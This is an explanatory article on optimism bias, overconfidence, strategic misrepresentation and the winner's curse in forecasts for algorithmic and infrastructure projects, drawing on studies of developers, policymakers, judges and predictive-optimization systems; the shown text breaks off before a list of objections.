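# Optimism bias in building and approving algorithmic systems

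## What optimism bias is and how it weakens scrutiny

Optimism bias is the systematic tendency to overestimate the chance of good outcomes and underestimate the chance of bad ones. Psychologists first studied it by asking people how likely they were to experience events such as divorce, illness or robbery. Economists and planners later used it to explain why large projects so often cost more and deliver less than their sponsors forecast. The bias also matters for algorithmic systems, meaning software that makes, ranks or advises on decisions, together with the data, staff and procedures around it. Before a hospital adopts a tool that ranks patients by risk, or a ministry starts screening benefit claims by computer, someone has to decide how much to spend on looking for faults, and a person who expects few faults will not want to spend much.

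### Terms and measures

The oldest measure of optimism bias comes from the psychologist Neil Weinstein, who first described the effect. He asked people whether an event was more or less likely to happen to them than to others like them. One person's favourable answer doesn't show bias, because a lifelong non-smoker may be right to expect a lower risk of lung cancer than average. The method therefore works only for groups. If a group's average answer for a bad event falls below "same as everyone else", the group as a whole looks too hopeful.

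Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn showed that even that inference can fail, because rational people can produce the same result when the event is rare. For example, if a disease strikes 5 people in 100 and everyone knows whether they will get it, 95 people might rightly answer −1, or "less likely than average", on a scale from −3 to +3, while the other five answer +3. The mean is −0.8, which looks like optimism although nobody has made a mistake. The experiments in *Unrealistic comparative optimism* followed up this criticism by testing for a bias caused by wishful thinking, and four of them found no sign of one.

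The planning fallacy is narrower than optimism bias. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky coined the term in 1979 for the habit of underestimating how long a task will take, even when one knows that similar tasks overran. Later definitions add cost and risk. It is also easier to measure, because researchers can compare a prediction with the time the task actually took. Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross did this in 1994 with 37 psychology students who were writing theses. On average, the students expected to need 33.9 days, or 48.6 days if everything went as badly as it could, but they took 55.5 days.

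Kahneman and Tversky explain the bias by what people base their forecasts on. Someone who takes the inside view works forward from the plan itself, including its steps, team and deadline. Someone who takes the outside view starts from the results of similar past projects and asks why this one should differ. A supervisor who knew only that last year's theses took 55 days would have made a more accurate forecast than most of the students did. But people can know the record and still not use it. Canadian taxpayers in a 1997 survey remembered how late they usually sent in their forms, yet expected to be quicker this time, and posted them about a week later than predicted.

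Overconfidence means being surer than one's accuracy warrants. Researchers measure it by calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of correct answers. For *Behavioural Government*, a 2018 report for the Behavioural Insights Team (a company then part-owned by the UK government), Hallsworth, Egan and colleagues asked 1,154 subscribers to the team's newsletter general-knowledge questions. The average respondent got 60% right and was 72% confident. Even when respondents said they were certain, they were right only 85% of the time. The report treats optimism bias as one kind of overconfidence, but it helps to distinguish them. Optimism shifts the centre of a forecast towards better outcomes, while overconfidence makes its range too narrow, so a pessimistic forecaster can still be badly overconfident.

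### The dispute over good news and bad news

Sharot, Korn and Dolan (2011), in *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality*, proposed that people stay too hopeful despite experience because they take in good news more readily than bad. As Scientific American's *Neural Responses Reveal Our Optimistic Bent* describes the experiment, 19 people aged 19 to 27 estimated their chances of experiencing 80 unpleasant events, saw how often each event happens to people like them, and estimated again. On the whole, they changed their estimates more when the true figure was better than they had feared than when it was worse. This pattern appeared in 15 of the 19 people (79%).

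Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016), in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating*, argued that this pattern is a statistical artefact, partly because the original scoring can misclassify good news as bad. Suppose a woman puts her own risk of robbery at 10% and the average person's at 40%, and then learns that the average is 30%. This is good news for her, since the average risk is lower than she thought, but the original scoring classes it as bad news because 30% is higher than 10%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much she should change her estimate. Her own odds (10 to 90) are one sixth of the odds she gave the average person (40 to 60), and one sixth of the new average odds (30 to 70) corresponds to a probability of about 6.7%. A rational woman would therefore lower her estimate, but the original scoring would treat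 this as ignoring bad news.

Rare events also cause problems here. When most of the true figures are low, estimates that are too high have more room to fall than estimates that are too low have to rise, so even random revisions look larger after good news. If this explains the apparent optimism, people should look pessimistic about rare pleasant events. Discover's *The Myth of the Optimism Bias?* identified this as the crucial prediction, and Shah and colleagues reported this pessimism. They found no evidence of optimistic updating across five experiments and argued that no robust test for it yet existed.

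In *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, Garrett and Sharot (2017) agreed that skewed lists of events create false biases, but argued that their critics' own lists had this problem. They simulated 1,000 experiments with random answers on the lists that Shah and colleagues had used, and every one showed false optimism about bad events and false pessimism about good ones. With events centred on 50%, a difference appeared in only 5% of runs, about what chance allows. They then asked people about everyday events in the coming month, using a balanced list, and found optimistic updating for both pleasant and unpleasant events. They also responded to criticism of how trials were sorted into good and bad news. They replied that earlier studies had re-sorted the trials by people's beliefs about the average, and the asymmetry had survived. *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating*, a study from another laboratory,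 supports them. It found that real participants changed their beliefs more in response to good news, a pattern that simulated Bayesian participants did not show.

The critics then tested neutral events, which nobody has reason to hope for or fear. Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Optimism where there is none*, reported asymmetric updating for these events, where optimism cannot be the cause. Garrett and Sharot (2023), in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, tested 100 people on events such as buying laundry detergent and found no asymmetry. They had not preregistered the study, meaning they had not publicly fixed its analysis in advance. They also reanalysed the critics' data, but this did not cleanly refute the earlier result. Of four alternative methods applied to all 500 of the critics' participants, one still gave a clear asymmetry and the other three fell just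 short of significance (p-values of 0.06 and 0.07).

One replication deserves extra weight because Punit Shah, the lead author of the 2016 critique, co-wrote it. *Is depression associated with reduced optimistic belief updating?* (Hobbs, Vozarova and colleagues, 2022) found that healthy people changed their estimates more after good news than after bad news about unpleasant events, and that people with depression did not. A pure artefact of the task should appear in both groups, unless their starting estimates differ. The results for pleasant events were inconclusive.

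The effect fades outside this one task. In *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning*, Thaler (2020) tested more than 1,500 people on topics such as cancer survival rates, infant mortality and other people's happiness, where news can be good or bad without affecting the reader's ego. His estimate of their bias towards good news was zero, with little uncertainty. Alexander Coutts compared news about people's own qualities, news about money and news of no value to them, and found the same lopsided updating of beliefs in all three, so wishful thinking can't explain it. In *Optimistic bias in updating beliefs about climate change*, Kube, Huhn and Menzel found a small effect for climate forecasts but did not replicate it in a second, smaller sample.

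*How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias for Estimating Self-Risk* (Garrett and Sharot, 2014) may explain the mixed record. It found that the asymmetry held when people judged their own risks, but that prior beliefs could account for it when they judged risks to the population. Together with Thaler's result, this suggests that the tendency to favour good news, if it is real, requires a personal stake. A team judging its own system has such a stake, while an official reading about a programme in another country mostly doesn't. Applying the findings to these cases is an extrapolation, since none of the experiments involved projects. The dispute doesn't affect the evidence for the planning fallacy, which comes from the gap between forecasts and results and doesn't depend on how people revise their beliefs.

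### Evidence on developers

*Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (Mohanani, Salman and colleagues, 2017) reviews 65 articles from 1990 to 2016, covering 37 biases in people who write software. Anchoring, the habit of sticking too close to a starting figure, was the most studied, with 26 articles. Overconfidence had 16 and optimism only 6.

The finding most often drawn from these few studies is that technical staff are more optimistic than managers, but it rests on one study of estimates for web development tasks. Mohanani and colleagues find it surprising because it implies that knowing more about a task can make the estimate worse. The inside view would explain this, since a developer can picture each step of the work and imagines it going well. But the mapping study classifies managers inconsistently. Its text gives managers as an example of non-technical staff, while its table lists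 project managers among the technical roles. It is safer to conclude that people closer to the technical work were more optimistic in that one study, which does not establish that managers' judgments are realistic.

Students on a software development course gave estimate ranges that were far too narrow, and they were too optimistic about hard tasks and too pessimistic about easy ones. Practitioners judged concrete, near risks better than abstract, distant ones, so they may be worse at judging harms that appear a year after launch. People who were asked how much effort a piece of work needed gave less optimistic answers than people who were asked how much they could finish in a set number of hours.

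One article suggests that overconfident professionals neglect requirements analysis, which establishes what the system has to do, and so start from a shallow or wrong understanding of the problem. The evidence is firmer on confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits one's beliefs. Several studies found that developers write and run more tests that show a program working than tests that could make it fail, and others linked the bias to more defects after release. Confirmation bias is distinct from optimism bias, but the two would be hard to tell apart in a team that is sure its code works.

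Most of the empirical studies were laboratory experiments, and Mohanani and colleagues warn that a bias shown in a laboratory may not have a significant effect on real projects. They also found no strong evidence that any remedy works; every technique proposed in the literature was untested.

### Evidence on policymakers

*How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) reports an experiment that included actual policymakers. Its 400 respondents were recruited mostly through workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, typically programme officers and mid-level ministry staff. The rest were researchers and policy practitioners, such as the banks' own operational staff.

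Vivalt and Coville asked each respondent to consider two hypothetical programmes, cash payments to families and school meals, in a place where 90% of children were already enrolled in school. For each programme, respondents assigned probabilities to the possible effects on enrolment. They then saw two invented results, described as replications of the same study, one of which was two percentage points above or below their own average guess. Some respondents saw wide confidence intervals (the margin of uncertainty around a result), some saw narrow ones and some saw none. All respondents then assigned their probabilities again.

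Vivalt and Coville summarised each person's response in a number, k:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (new result − old estimate)

A k of 0 means that someone ignores the evidence, while a k of 1 means that they fully adopt the study's estimate. For a Bayesian, k equals the variance of the prior belief divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the study's estimate. If the belief and the estimate are equally uncertain, k is 0.5, and a person who expected 3 points and reads a study that found 5 should move to 4. If the study's standard error is three times the standard deviation of the belief, k falls to 0.1 and the person should move only to 3.2.

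Respondents departed from this standard in two ways. Those who got good news had about twice the odds of moving more than halfway to the new result, which Vivalt and Coville call asymmetric optimism. Respondents also reacted too little to the width of the confidence intervals, which is called variance neglect. The evidence for asymmetric optimism is stronger. It was significant in most versions of the analysis, though not when Vivalt and Coville kept only k values between 0 and 1. The tests for variance neglect often missed significance. The answers were noisy (only 55% of the k values fell between 0 and 1), and nobody was paid for accuracy.

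To show what such biases would do over time, Vivalt and Coville simulated a typical respondent who reads six new studies. The respondent ends up expecting a gain of 4.5 points, only about 9% more than the 4.1 expected by a Bayesian with the same starting beliefs. The effect on uncertainty is much larger. The respondent's 95% range is 2.2 points wide, about 30% narrower than the Bayesian's 3.2.

Policymakers began with higher expectations than researchers and held them more firmly, though they reported less familiarity with the programmes. Yet their expectations were spread much like 36 real estimates of the effect of cash payments on enrolment, which averaged 4.4 points. This suggests that their expectations were reasonable as a group, although individual policymakers were probably too sure of their own. The two groups did not differ significantly in how they handled new evidence, but the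 estimates are too rough to rule out a difference. An agency that asks researchers to review a proposal therefore gets different starting beliefs, but perhaps the same lean towards good news. Changing how evidence is presented may be a simpler remedy, since respondents came closer to the Bayesian standard when they saw sample sizes instead of the equivalent confidence intervals.

Hallsworth and colleagues gathered further evidence on officials and politicians. In a study of 579 US officials working on climate change, the more experienced ones overrated their own knowledge most, and those who overrated it more were likelier to make choices the researchers classed as risky. These included opposing basic measures to reduce risk, which an official might do for political reasons without being overconfident. Another team asked members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel how sure they were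 of re-election and compared their answers with polls and past results. In a curve fitted to the data, the predicted chance of picking the risky option in a policy scenario rose from 0.3% for the least overconfident members to 83.3% for the most overconfident. Both studies are correlational.

The same report cites a review of 258 transport projects from 1910 to 1998. Costs were 28% above forecast on average, nearly nine projects in ten overran, and the forecasts did not improve over the 88 years. The cause of the error is open to dispute. Some of it may be strategic misrepresentation, the deliberate use of a favourable forecast to win approval. Hallsworth and colleagues also point to group discussion, which tends to make people more confident and more optimistic about how long a task will take. They caution that merely telling people about their biases can backfire, because people who look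 for bias in themselves and find none become more certain that they are objective.

Most direct evidence on optimism, then, comes from studies of general planning, not of people who build or approve algorithms. The software studies come closest, but they mainly concern estimates of effort. It is reasonable to expect a team that underestimates its schedule to underestimate its faults too, but the studies above did not measure that.

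### How a low estimate leads to a skipped check

Optimism can weaken scrutiny without any ill will or laziness, because a team that underestimates the chance of a fault will also undervalue the checks that would catch it. Suppose a check costs £50,000 and catches 80% of faults that would otherwise cost £1 million. Its expected value is the chance of a fault × 0.8 × £1 million, so it pays for itself whenever that chance exceeds 6.25%. If the true chance is 20%, the check is worth £160,000, a net gain of £110,000. A team that reasons correctly but believes the chance is 5% values the check at only £40,000, less than it costs, and skips it.

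In the example, a team that believes the chance of a fault is 10% when it is actually 20% underestimates the risk by half, but still runs the check. Optimism does damage only when it lowers the check's estimated value below its cost, so expensive checks are the most likely to be skipped. If the true chance is 5%, skipping the check is correct. A team can also underestimate the cost of a fault. If it correctly puts the chance at 20% but thinks a fault would cost £300,000, it values the check at £48,000 and skips it too.

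Overconfidence causes harm in a different way. Suppose two teams both have a best estimate of 5%. One is certain of it. The other thinks there is a four-in-five chance that the figure is 1% and a one-in-five chance that it is 21%, which also averages 5%. Neither would buy the full check straight away, but the doubtful team would pay for a quick preliminary look to find out which figure is right. If it is 21%, the full check would bring a net gain of £118,000, so the preliminary look is worth up to a fifth of that, £23,600. The certain team would pay nothing for it because it believes it has nothing to learn.

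The same calculation comes up at three points in the life of an algorithmic system: when people set its goal, while they develop it, and once its outcomes start to arrive. At the first point, the check is whether an algorithm suits the problem and whether the data record what matters. The Alan Turing Institute's *Bias Mitigation*, a catalogue of biases for AI project teams that offers definitions but no measurements, lists two errors that make this check seem unnecessary. One is the McNamara fallacy, the belief that quantitative information is worth more than any other kind. The other is naive realism, as when a team treats "employability" as an objective quantity that exam grades can predict.

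During development, the checks are tests that could reveal the model's failures, such as trying it on people or places absent from its training data. The Alan Turing Institute places optimism bias in project planning, where a team allows too little time, and notes that the trouble appears later, when engineers have to make the model work in a live service. By then the schedule has usually slipped, and testing is among the few things left to cut.

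Once the system is in use, the check is to compare what it does with what its sponsors promised. If nobody does this, faults go unrecorded, so the team that believed in 5% sees nothing to contradict that figure and uses it again in its next project.

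## Telling bias from incentives, selection and justified confidence

An inflated forecast can have causes other than its author's optimism. The author may have raised the figure on purpose to win approval. The figure may also be an honest estimate that is too high only because the sponsor picked the highest of several, or it may rest on a belief, shared by everyone involved, that technology will fix whatever goes wrong. The cause matters because the remedies differ. For example, data on past projects can correct an honest but overly hopeful forecaster, but one who inflates the figure on purpose may already know those data.

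### Honest optimism

Honest optimism is easiest to recognise where nobody gains from a favourable forecast. The students who underestimated how long their theses would take had no funder to persuade, nor did the taxpayers who expected to post their forms sooner than they did. In a software team, useful signs are that people give the same date in private as in the proposal, or accept a contract that penalises them for delay. Such people have no reason to resist evidence from similar projects, but researchers disagree about how people take in bad news, so it is unclear how far they will revise their forecasts.

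Nobody knows how much of the overrun in real projects comes from optimism bias. Chen, Ahiaga-Dagbui and colleagues (2023), in *Toward a Deeper Understanding of Optimism Bias and Transport Project Cost Overrun*, warn that people increasingly accept without question that it is the main cause. Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, finds little conclusive evidence for that view, and his data on Swedish roads and railways suggest a more mundane error. Estimated costs rose by almost 60% on average between a project's first entry in the national plan and the point where it was ready to build, but a minority of projects with very large increases pulled up that average. Half of the projects rose by 20% or less, and the most common change was close to zero.

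Eliasson infers that early estimates reflect a project's most likely cost, which can differ from its average cost. Suppose that moving an agency's records to a new system costs £1m in eight cases out of ten and £3m in the other two. An estimator who always says £1m is right about the most likely cost, but the average is £1.4m. This gap doesn't come from optimism, so the sponsor should address it by asking for the average and the range.

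### Strategic misrepresentation

Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), whose review of 258 transport projects was mentioned earlier, concluded in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* that lying best explained the overruns. They reached this conclusion largely by elimination. If forecasters merely lacked good data and methods, they argued, their errors would fall on both sides of zero, yet the great majority of projects overran. Errors should also have shrunk as methods improved, but they hadn't. Optimism could explain why the errors were one-sided, but they did not believe that a whole profession could stay hopeful for 70 years without learning. This left money and politics as explanations, since engineers and builders earn fees if a project goes ahead, and cities compete for grants from a limited budget.

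Interviews gave this some direct support. Planners, engineers and economists told Martin Wachs, who studied American transit planning, that they had "cooked" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. According to *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), people interviewed later about British transport projects found that consultants seemed more concerned with justifying projects than with scrutinising them.

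Flyvbjerg and colleagues said they had not given final proof, and critics have disputed most steps in their argument. Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, in a 2003 exchange with Flyvbjerg in *Harvard Business Review*, questioned the assumption that experts learn from their own and other people's mistakes. If experts don't, optimism remains a possible explanation. The statistical evidence on learning is also inconclusive. The tests found no significant trend in accuracy over time, either in the 111 projects with a known decision date or in the 246 with a known completion date, but this does not show that accuracy stayed the same.

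Osland and Strand (2010), in *The Politics and Institutions of Project Approval*, pointed out that Flyvbjerg had no data on rejected proposals, so he could not show that the most misrepresented proposals won. They accepted that some planners lie, but a few admissions don't show that lying is the main cause. They also found the theory hard to refute, since a planner who denies lying could be lying to the researcher too. They added that Norwegian research gave little support to the idea that scheming planners get projects approved. More often, politicians made the decisions and neglected the planners' analyses.

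In *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2021), Flyvbjerg recounts that he and Kahneman came to agree that both optimism and misrepresentation distort forecasts, and that the balance depends on the stakes and the political pressure. Small projects that top managers ignore mostly suffer from honest optimism. When a minister or chief executive must have the project, misrepresentation is likely to dominate, with optimism added to it. On this view, a hospital department with an inflated forecast for a scheduling tool is probably mistaken, while a ministry that has already announced a national fraud-detection system deserves more suspicion. Flyvbjerg offers this as a proposition, and it is better suited to choosing which forecasts to investigate than to proving that anyone misrepresented them.

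The more useful signs are whether the individual forecaster gains from approval, whether they lose anything if the forecast fails, whether the estimate moved just past the approval threshold after someone senior objected to it, and whether the forecaster would bet on the official figure. Eliasson uses the same reasoning to argue that the Swedish Transport Administration has little incentive to understate a project's cost, because its budget doesn't depend on individual estimates, although the project's outside promoters do have one.

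More training in forecasting won't prevent deliberate distortion. The sponsor needs to get an estimate from someone who gains nothing from approval, or change the forecaster's incentives. Flyvbjerg and colleagues proposed financial, professional and even criminal penalties for consistent or foreseeable errors. Outside review has better evidence behind it. Eliasson cites research from Norway that found overruns fell sharply after the government introduced external checks of early cost estimates.

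### Selection

Even if every forecaster is honest and unbiased, proposals chosen for their high estimates will tend to deliver less than forecast. Suppose that five teams each propose a system worth £1m. Each team's estimate is right on average but contains a random error with a standard deviation of £0.3m. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of the five averages about 1.16 standard deviations above zero. The highest estimate therefore averages 1 + 1.16 × 0.3, or about £1.35m, and a sponsor who believes it will overvalue the system by about £350,000 on average. With twenty teams, the highest estimate averages about £1.56m. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value.

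Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, proved that such a bias appears whenever uncertain forecasts influence which projects go ahead. This undercuts Flyvbjerg's claim that honest errors would fall evenly around zero, because he observed only chosen projects. To see how large the effect could be, they took 461 road and rail projects that had competed for a place in Sweden's investment plan. They treated the recorded costs and benefits as the true ones, added random errors, and picked the 100 projects with the highest resulting benefit-cost ratios. Errors with a standard deviation of 30% produced average cost overruns and benefit shortfalls of about 15% among the chosen projects, and a standard deviation of 50% produced averages of around 30%.

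Average cost overruns in 21 earlier studies ranged from 0% to 50%, so selection alone could account for much of what Flyvbjerg attributed to lying. But Eliasson and Fosgerau say they can refute his argument, not his conclusion, and they accept that there is substantial evidence of deliberate deception.

An approval board that responds to disappointing results by raising its threshold will be more disappointed next time. If every proposal is truly worth £1m and the board approves only estimates above £1.3m, the approved estimates average £1.46m. If it raises the threshold to £1.6m, they average £1.71m, but the systems are still worth £1m each. When proposals differ in value, a higher threshold selects better ones on average, so it may still be worth having, but putting the winning estimate in the budget is a mistake. *Valuing Winners* (2026) draws this distinction for randomised experiments,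 where choosing the option with the highest estimate can be right even though the estimate is too high.

The sponsor should mark down the winner's estimated value more when the proposals' true values differ less. If the true values vary as much as the estimation errors, the sponsor should halve the winner's lead over the average proposal, just as a Bayesian would move halfway towards a study that is as uncertain as her own belief. If the proposals are all equally good, the whole lead is noise. A simpler remedy is to estimate the winner's value again with data that was not used to choose it.

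Having an independent team re-estimate all the proposals, including the losers, also helps identify why the winner's estimate was inflated. If selection was the cause, the winner's figure will tend to fall while the losers' figures tend to rise. If all the figures fall, the original teams were probably too optimistic or deliberately inflated their numbers.

Selection is harder to spot when it happens inside the algorithm. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) studies systems that choose an action for each person, such as the city where a refugee should settle. Developers train a model on past cases to predict each refugee's chance of finding work in each city, and the system assigns refugees to cities with good predictions. Nobody can observe how a refugee would have done in another city, so developers often use a predictive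 model to calculate the benefit as well. But the system favours cities where its model overestimates a refugee's chances, and the reported benefit includes those errors.

To measure the problem, Bastani and colleagues simulated refugees for whom no method of assignment could beat a random one. The usual calculation still showed an employment gain of around 60%. Published studies of refugee matching had reported gains of 22% to 75%. In the journal *Management Science*, 53 of 55 papers on data-driven decisions relied on this kind of calculation. Designing the system on one half of the data and evaluating it on the other isn't enough to prevent such false gains, because models trained on the two halves can share the same errors.

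Developers can use a sounder method if past assignments were made by chance and they know the probabilities. They can look only at refugees who happened to go where the system would have sent them, giving more weight to those whose placement was less likely. The simulation doesn't show that real matching systems are useless. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism privately, one of the original research teams used sounder methods like this to establish its system's gains.

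### A shared belief in a technical fix

Sometimes an independent reviewer doesn't help, because the reviewer shares the sponsor's faith in technology. *Techno-optimism and policy-pessimism in the public sector big data debate* (Vydra and Klievink, 2019) describes this faith and its opposite. Vydra and Klievink constructed both positions by taking arguments in the research literature to their logical extremes, so the paper doesn't show how many officials hold either view.

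The techno-optimist expects more and faster data to produce better and faster decisions. On this view, correlations in a large enough dataset can replace an understanding of causes, and problems such as privacy can be solved later by technology or law. The policy-pessimist answers that politicians pick the evidence that suits them and that negotiation takes as long as before. Real-time employment figures, for instance, don't make a labour-market policy work sooner, because people still need time to give notice and find jobs. A government also can't use correlations to work out how to reduce poverty.

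Putting off a problem such as privacy can be a mistake. Analysts remove some records and blur others so that no one can identify individuals in a dataset, but these changes can distort the conclusions they draw from it. Better methods improve the trade-off between privacy and accuracy without removing it. An agency that leaves privacy until after the pilot may therefore find that the version it can lawfully use doesn't perform like the one it tested.

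This belief differs from honest optimism about a project because it concerns technology in general. A reviewer can check every figure in a proposal without challenging the belief. Its sign is a known problem that the proposal leaves for later, with no owner, date or budget. A second opinion from the same field may add little, because the second expert probably shares the belief.

Vydra and Klievink recommend discussing a particular data source and method for a particular policy question. The general arguments on both sides are often weaker when applied to such specific cases. For example, privacy is a serious problem with individual search records but hardly one with aggregated search data. A short data history is a drawback for questions that governments have studied for decades, but it matters little for a recent subject such as online commerce, where the older sources don't go back far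 either.

### When confidence is justified

Pessimism about algorithms can be just as careless as optimism, because the alternative is usually a person, and people make mistakes too. *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2021) collects the evidence on American judges. In one study, New Jersey judges' predictions of whether 960 defendants would reoffend had a correlation of only about 0.2 with what happened over the next 20 years. In New York City, the most lenient fifth of judges released defendants before trial at a rate nearly 25 percentage points higher than the strictest fifth. Judges in Louisiana gave sentences about 6% longer after the state university's football team lost a game it was expected to win.

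Algorithms were supposed to fix this, and on the whole they disappointed. A review of 19 risk tools used in prisons and other correctional settings rated their accuracy "moderate at best". Some courts adopted a tool and drifted back to their old pattern of decisions within a few years. Ludwig and Mullainathan blame poor construction more than the technology, and they identify three recurring faults:

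- **Omitted payoffs.** The algorithm predicts one outcome when the decision depends on several. A prediction of reoffending suits a bail decision fairly well, but a judge who passes sentence also weighs remorse and blame.
- **Selective labels.** Nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have offended if released. Developers can't simply assume that this person would have behaved like a released defendant with a similar record, because the judge may have noticed something that isn't in the file.
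- **Overrides.** A person makes the final decision, and developers rarely work out when that person should depart from the algorithm's advice.

These faults persist because agencies often can't judge what they are buying, and no regulator requires trials like those a new medicine must pass.

Researchers can get around the problem of selective labels where courts assign cases more or less at random, because strict and lenient judges then see similar defendants. They take the people whom lenient judges released, let the algorithm choose which of them to detain until the detention rate matches that of the strict judges, and then compare the crime rates. Ludwig and Mullainathan report that such tests confirm that algorithms predict risk much more accurately than judges do.

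They also describe a tool for pre-trial release in New York City, which their research centre helped to build. The old tool recommended release for 32% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants. The new one recommended it for 83.9% and 83.5%. The city set the new tool's threshold using estimates of how many more people it could release without increasing missed court dates. This is the builders' own account, and the figures cover only the tool's recommendations, but if the estimates are roughly right, the old tool recommended holding many people who would have come back to court.

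Excessive caution can therefore harm people, and the cost of any check should include the delay it causes. In the earlier example, a check costs £50,000 and is worth £160,000 when the chance of a fault is 20%. If it also delays by six months a system that would bring benefits of £300,000 a year, the £150,000 of lost benefits raises its full cost to £200,000, which is more than it is worth. A sponsor can reasonably skip that check, though a cheaper or quicker one might still be worthwhile.

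People may also reject a good algorithm because they have seen it make mistakes, a tendency that Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named "algorithm aversion" in 2015. In their experiments, people who had seen an algorithm's forecasts and errors were less willing to rely on it than people who hadn't, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. A sponsor who abandons a tool after one embarrassing mistake, without checking how often staff make the same mistake, may be showing this aversion.

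But Ludwig and Mullainathan object that people who use the term tend to assume the algorithm is right. An algorithm can draw on far more past cases than a judge, while the judge can see things about the defendant that the data leave out. This extra information sometimes helps the judge correct the algorithm and sometimes misleads the judge. Finding out which requires checking whether decisions improve when people override the advice, allowing for the outcomes that nobody can observe.

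### Capability and benefit

Forecasts of AI capabilities have often been too low in recent years. In mathematics, for example, AI advanced faster than many forecasters expected. That is a good reason not to dismiss every high estimate as optimism bias.

But rapid progress in capability is only weak evidence that an organisation will gain from a particular system. The system has to predict the right thing, someone has to decide differently because of the prediction, and the improvement has to cover the costs. Any of these steps can fail even when the model works well. Some agencies allocate social programmes by predicted risk of crime, but they need to know who would benefit, and predicting risk more accurately doesn't identify those people. In New York, the new tool recommended release at almost the same rate for Black and white defendants, but judges' decisions still favoured white defendants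 by three percentage points.

Organisations can improve these later steps too. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite a breast cancer detection tool whose designers presented its results in a form that radiologists were used to, and diagnosis improved. So a ministry can be both too pessimistic about a model and too optimistic about its own project. It should ask for separate forecasts of the model's performance and of the change in decisions and results, and it should not accept evidence for the first as evidence for the second.

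Eliasson doubts that the cause of an inflated forecast matters much, since the remedy is always to reconsider the project as better information arrives and cancel it if necessary. That is sound advice for projects already under way, though many continue despite poor results. But anyone judging a forecast before approval still needs to know what would correct it. If more than one cause is at work, the sponsor will need to combine these safeguards.

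| Cause of a high forecast | Sign | Suitable safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Honest optimism | The forecaster gives the same figure in private and gains nothing from inflating it | Start from the results of similar projects; ask for the average and the range |
| Strategic misrepresentation | The forecaster gains from approval and loses nothing if the forecast fails | Get an estimate from someone with no stake; penalise foreseeable errors |
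| Selection | On re-estimation, the winner's figure falls and the losers' figures rise | Estimate the winner again with new data before setting the budget |
| Shared belief in a technical fix | The proposal leaves known problems for later, with no owner, date or budget | Bring in a reviewer from another field; ask about one data source, method and decision |
| Justified confidence | The system beats current decisions on all the outcomes that matter, in a test that allows for missing outcomes | Count the cost of delay; forecast the organisation's benefit separately |

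## Deciding whether the goal calls for an algorithm

An algorithm is easiest to reject before anyone has built it. A sponsor should first write down the decision that needs improving, how often it goes wrong now, what someone will do differently after seeing a prediction, and at least one way to reach the same goal without an algorithm. If any of these is missing, the sponsor can't tell whether a prediction would help.

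*Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance* (Vajiac, Frey and colleagues, 2024) describes a project with all four. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania must decide which tenants facing eviction get help with their rent, and it can help about 100 a month. It now takes applicants in the order they apply. In each group of tenants studied, about 75 became homeless within a year, and about 50 of those had never asked for help. The action is a payment that covers the rent owed. The simplest alternative is to rank tenants by how recently they used homelessness services, which takes one column of a spreadsheet.

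Of the 100 tenants whom the best models ranked highest, about 20 became homeless within a year. The number was 15 for the one-column rule and 3 for a rough approximation of the current queue, and would be 2 for random selection. The county could truthfully announce that a model is ten times better than chance, but the one-column rule would provide 13 of the roughly 18 extra cases.

### Predicting and helping

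Optimism makes this check easy to skip, because whether an outcome can be predicted is easily confused with whether predicting it will help. A strong pattern in the records is evidence only that the outcome can be predicted. Vajiac and colleagues spent months with county staff working out which decision they could improve before they formulated a modelling problem. They warn that researchers often start by asking what interesting problems they could explore with the data.

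The information that best predicts an outcome may be little help in deciding what to do about it. The number of weeks a tenant is behind on rent might predict eviction very well, but a caseworker needs to know whether the tenant lost a job or forgot to pay. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (2023) proves, in a simplified mathematical model, that the best measurement for predicting an outcome is almost never the best one for improving it.

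Mashiat, DiChristofano and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Eviction Prediction*, used records from St. Louis to measure how much more useful a more accurate model would be. They simulated caseworkers visiting the buildings that a model rated as risky. Adding information about landlords raised the model's chance of ranking a building with an eviction above a building without one from 84% to 89%. But the number of evictions the caseworkers found rose by less than 2%, from 919 to 936. The model did beat a simpler rule of visiting whole neighbourhoods with many recent evictions, which found 863 in the same working time. The simulation did not test whether the visits would keep anyone housed.

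### The argument against predictive optimization

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, argue that developers should have to justify predictive optimization systems before anyone uses them. These systems use machine learning (software that finds patterns in past cases) to predict a future outcome, and the prediction informs a decision about an individual. The definition excludes software that applies hand-written eligibility rules for welfare, because it doesn't learn from data or predict anything. It also excludes software that sends police to particular areas, because its decisions concern places rather than individuals.

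Wang and colleagues read 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 possible examples and examined eight that were widespread and had serious consequences.

| System | What it predicts | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | A defendant's risk before trial | Whether to release the defendant, or what bail to set |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Child maltreatment | Whether to investigate a family |
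| HireVue | Job performance | Whether to hire or interview someone |
| EAB Navigate | Dropping out of education | Whether to offer a student extra support |
| Upstart | Creditworthiness | Whether to lend, and at what rate |
| Facebook's suicide prediction | Suicide risk | Whether to request a welfare check |
| Optum ImpactPro | Medical risk | Whether to offer a place in a special care programme |
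| Velogica | Life insurance risk | Whether to offer a policy, and at what price |

They raise seven objections, and argue that no technical fix removes them:

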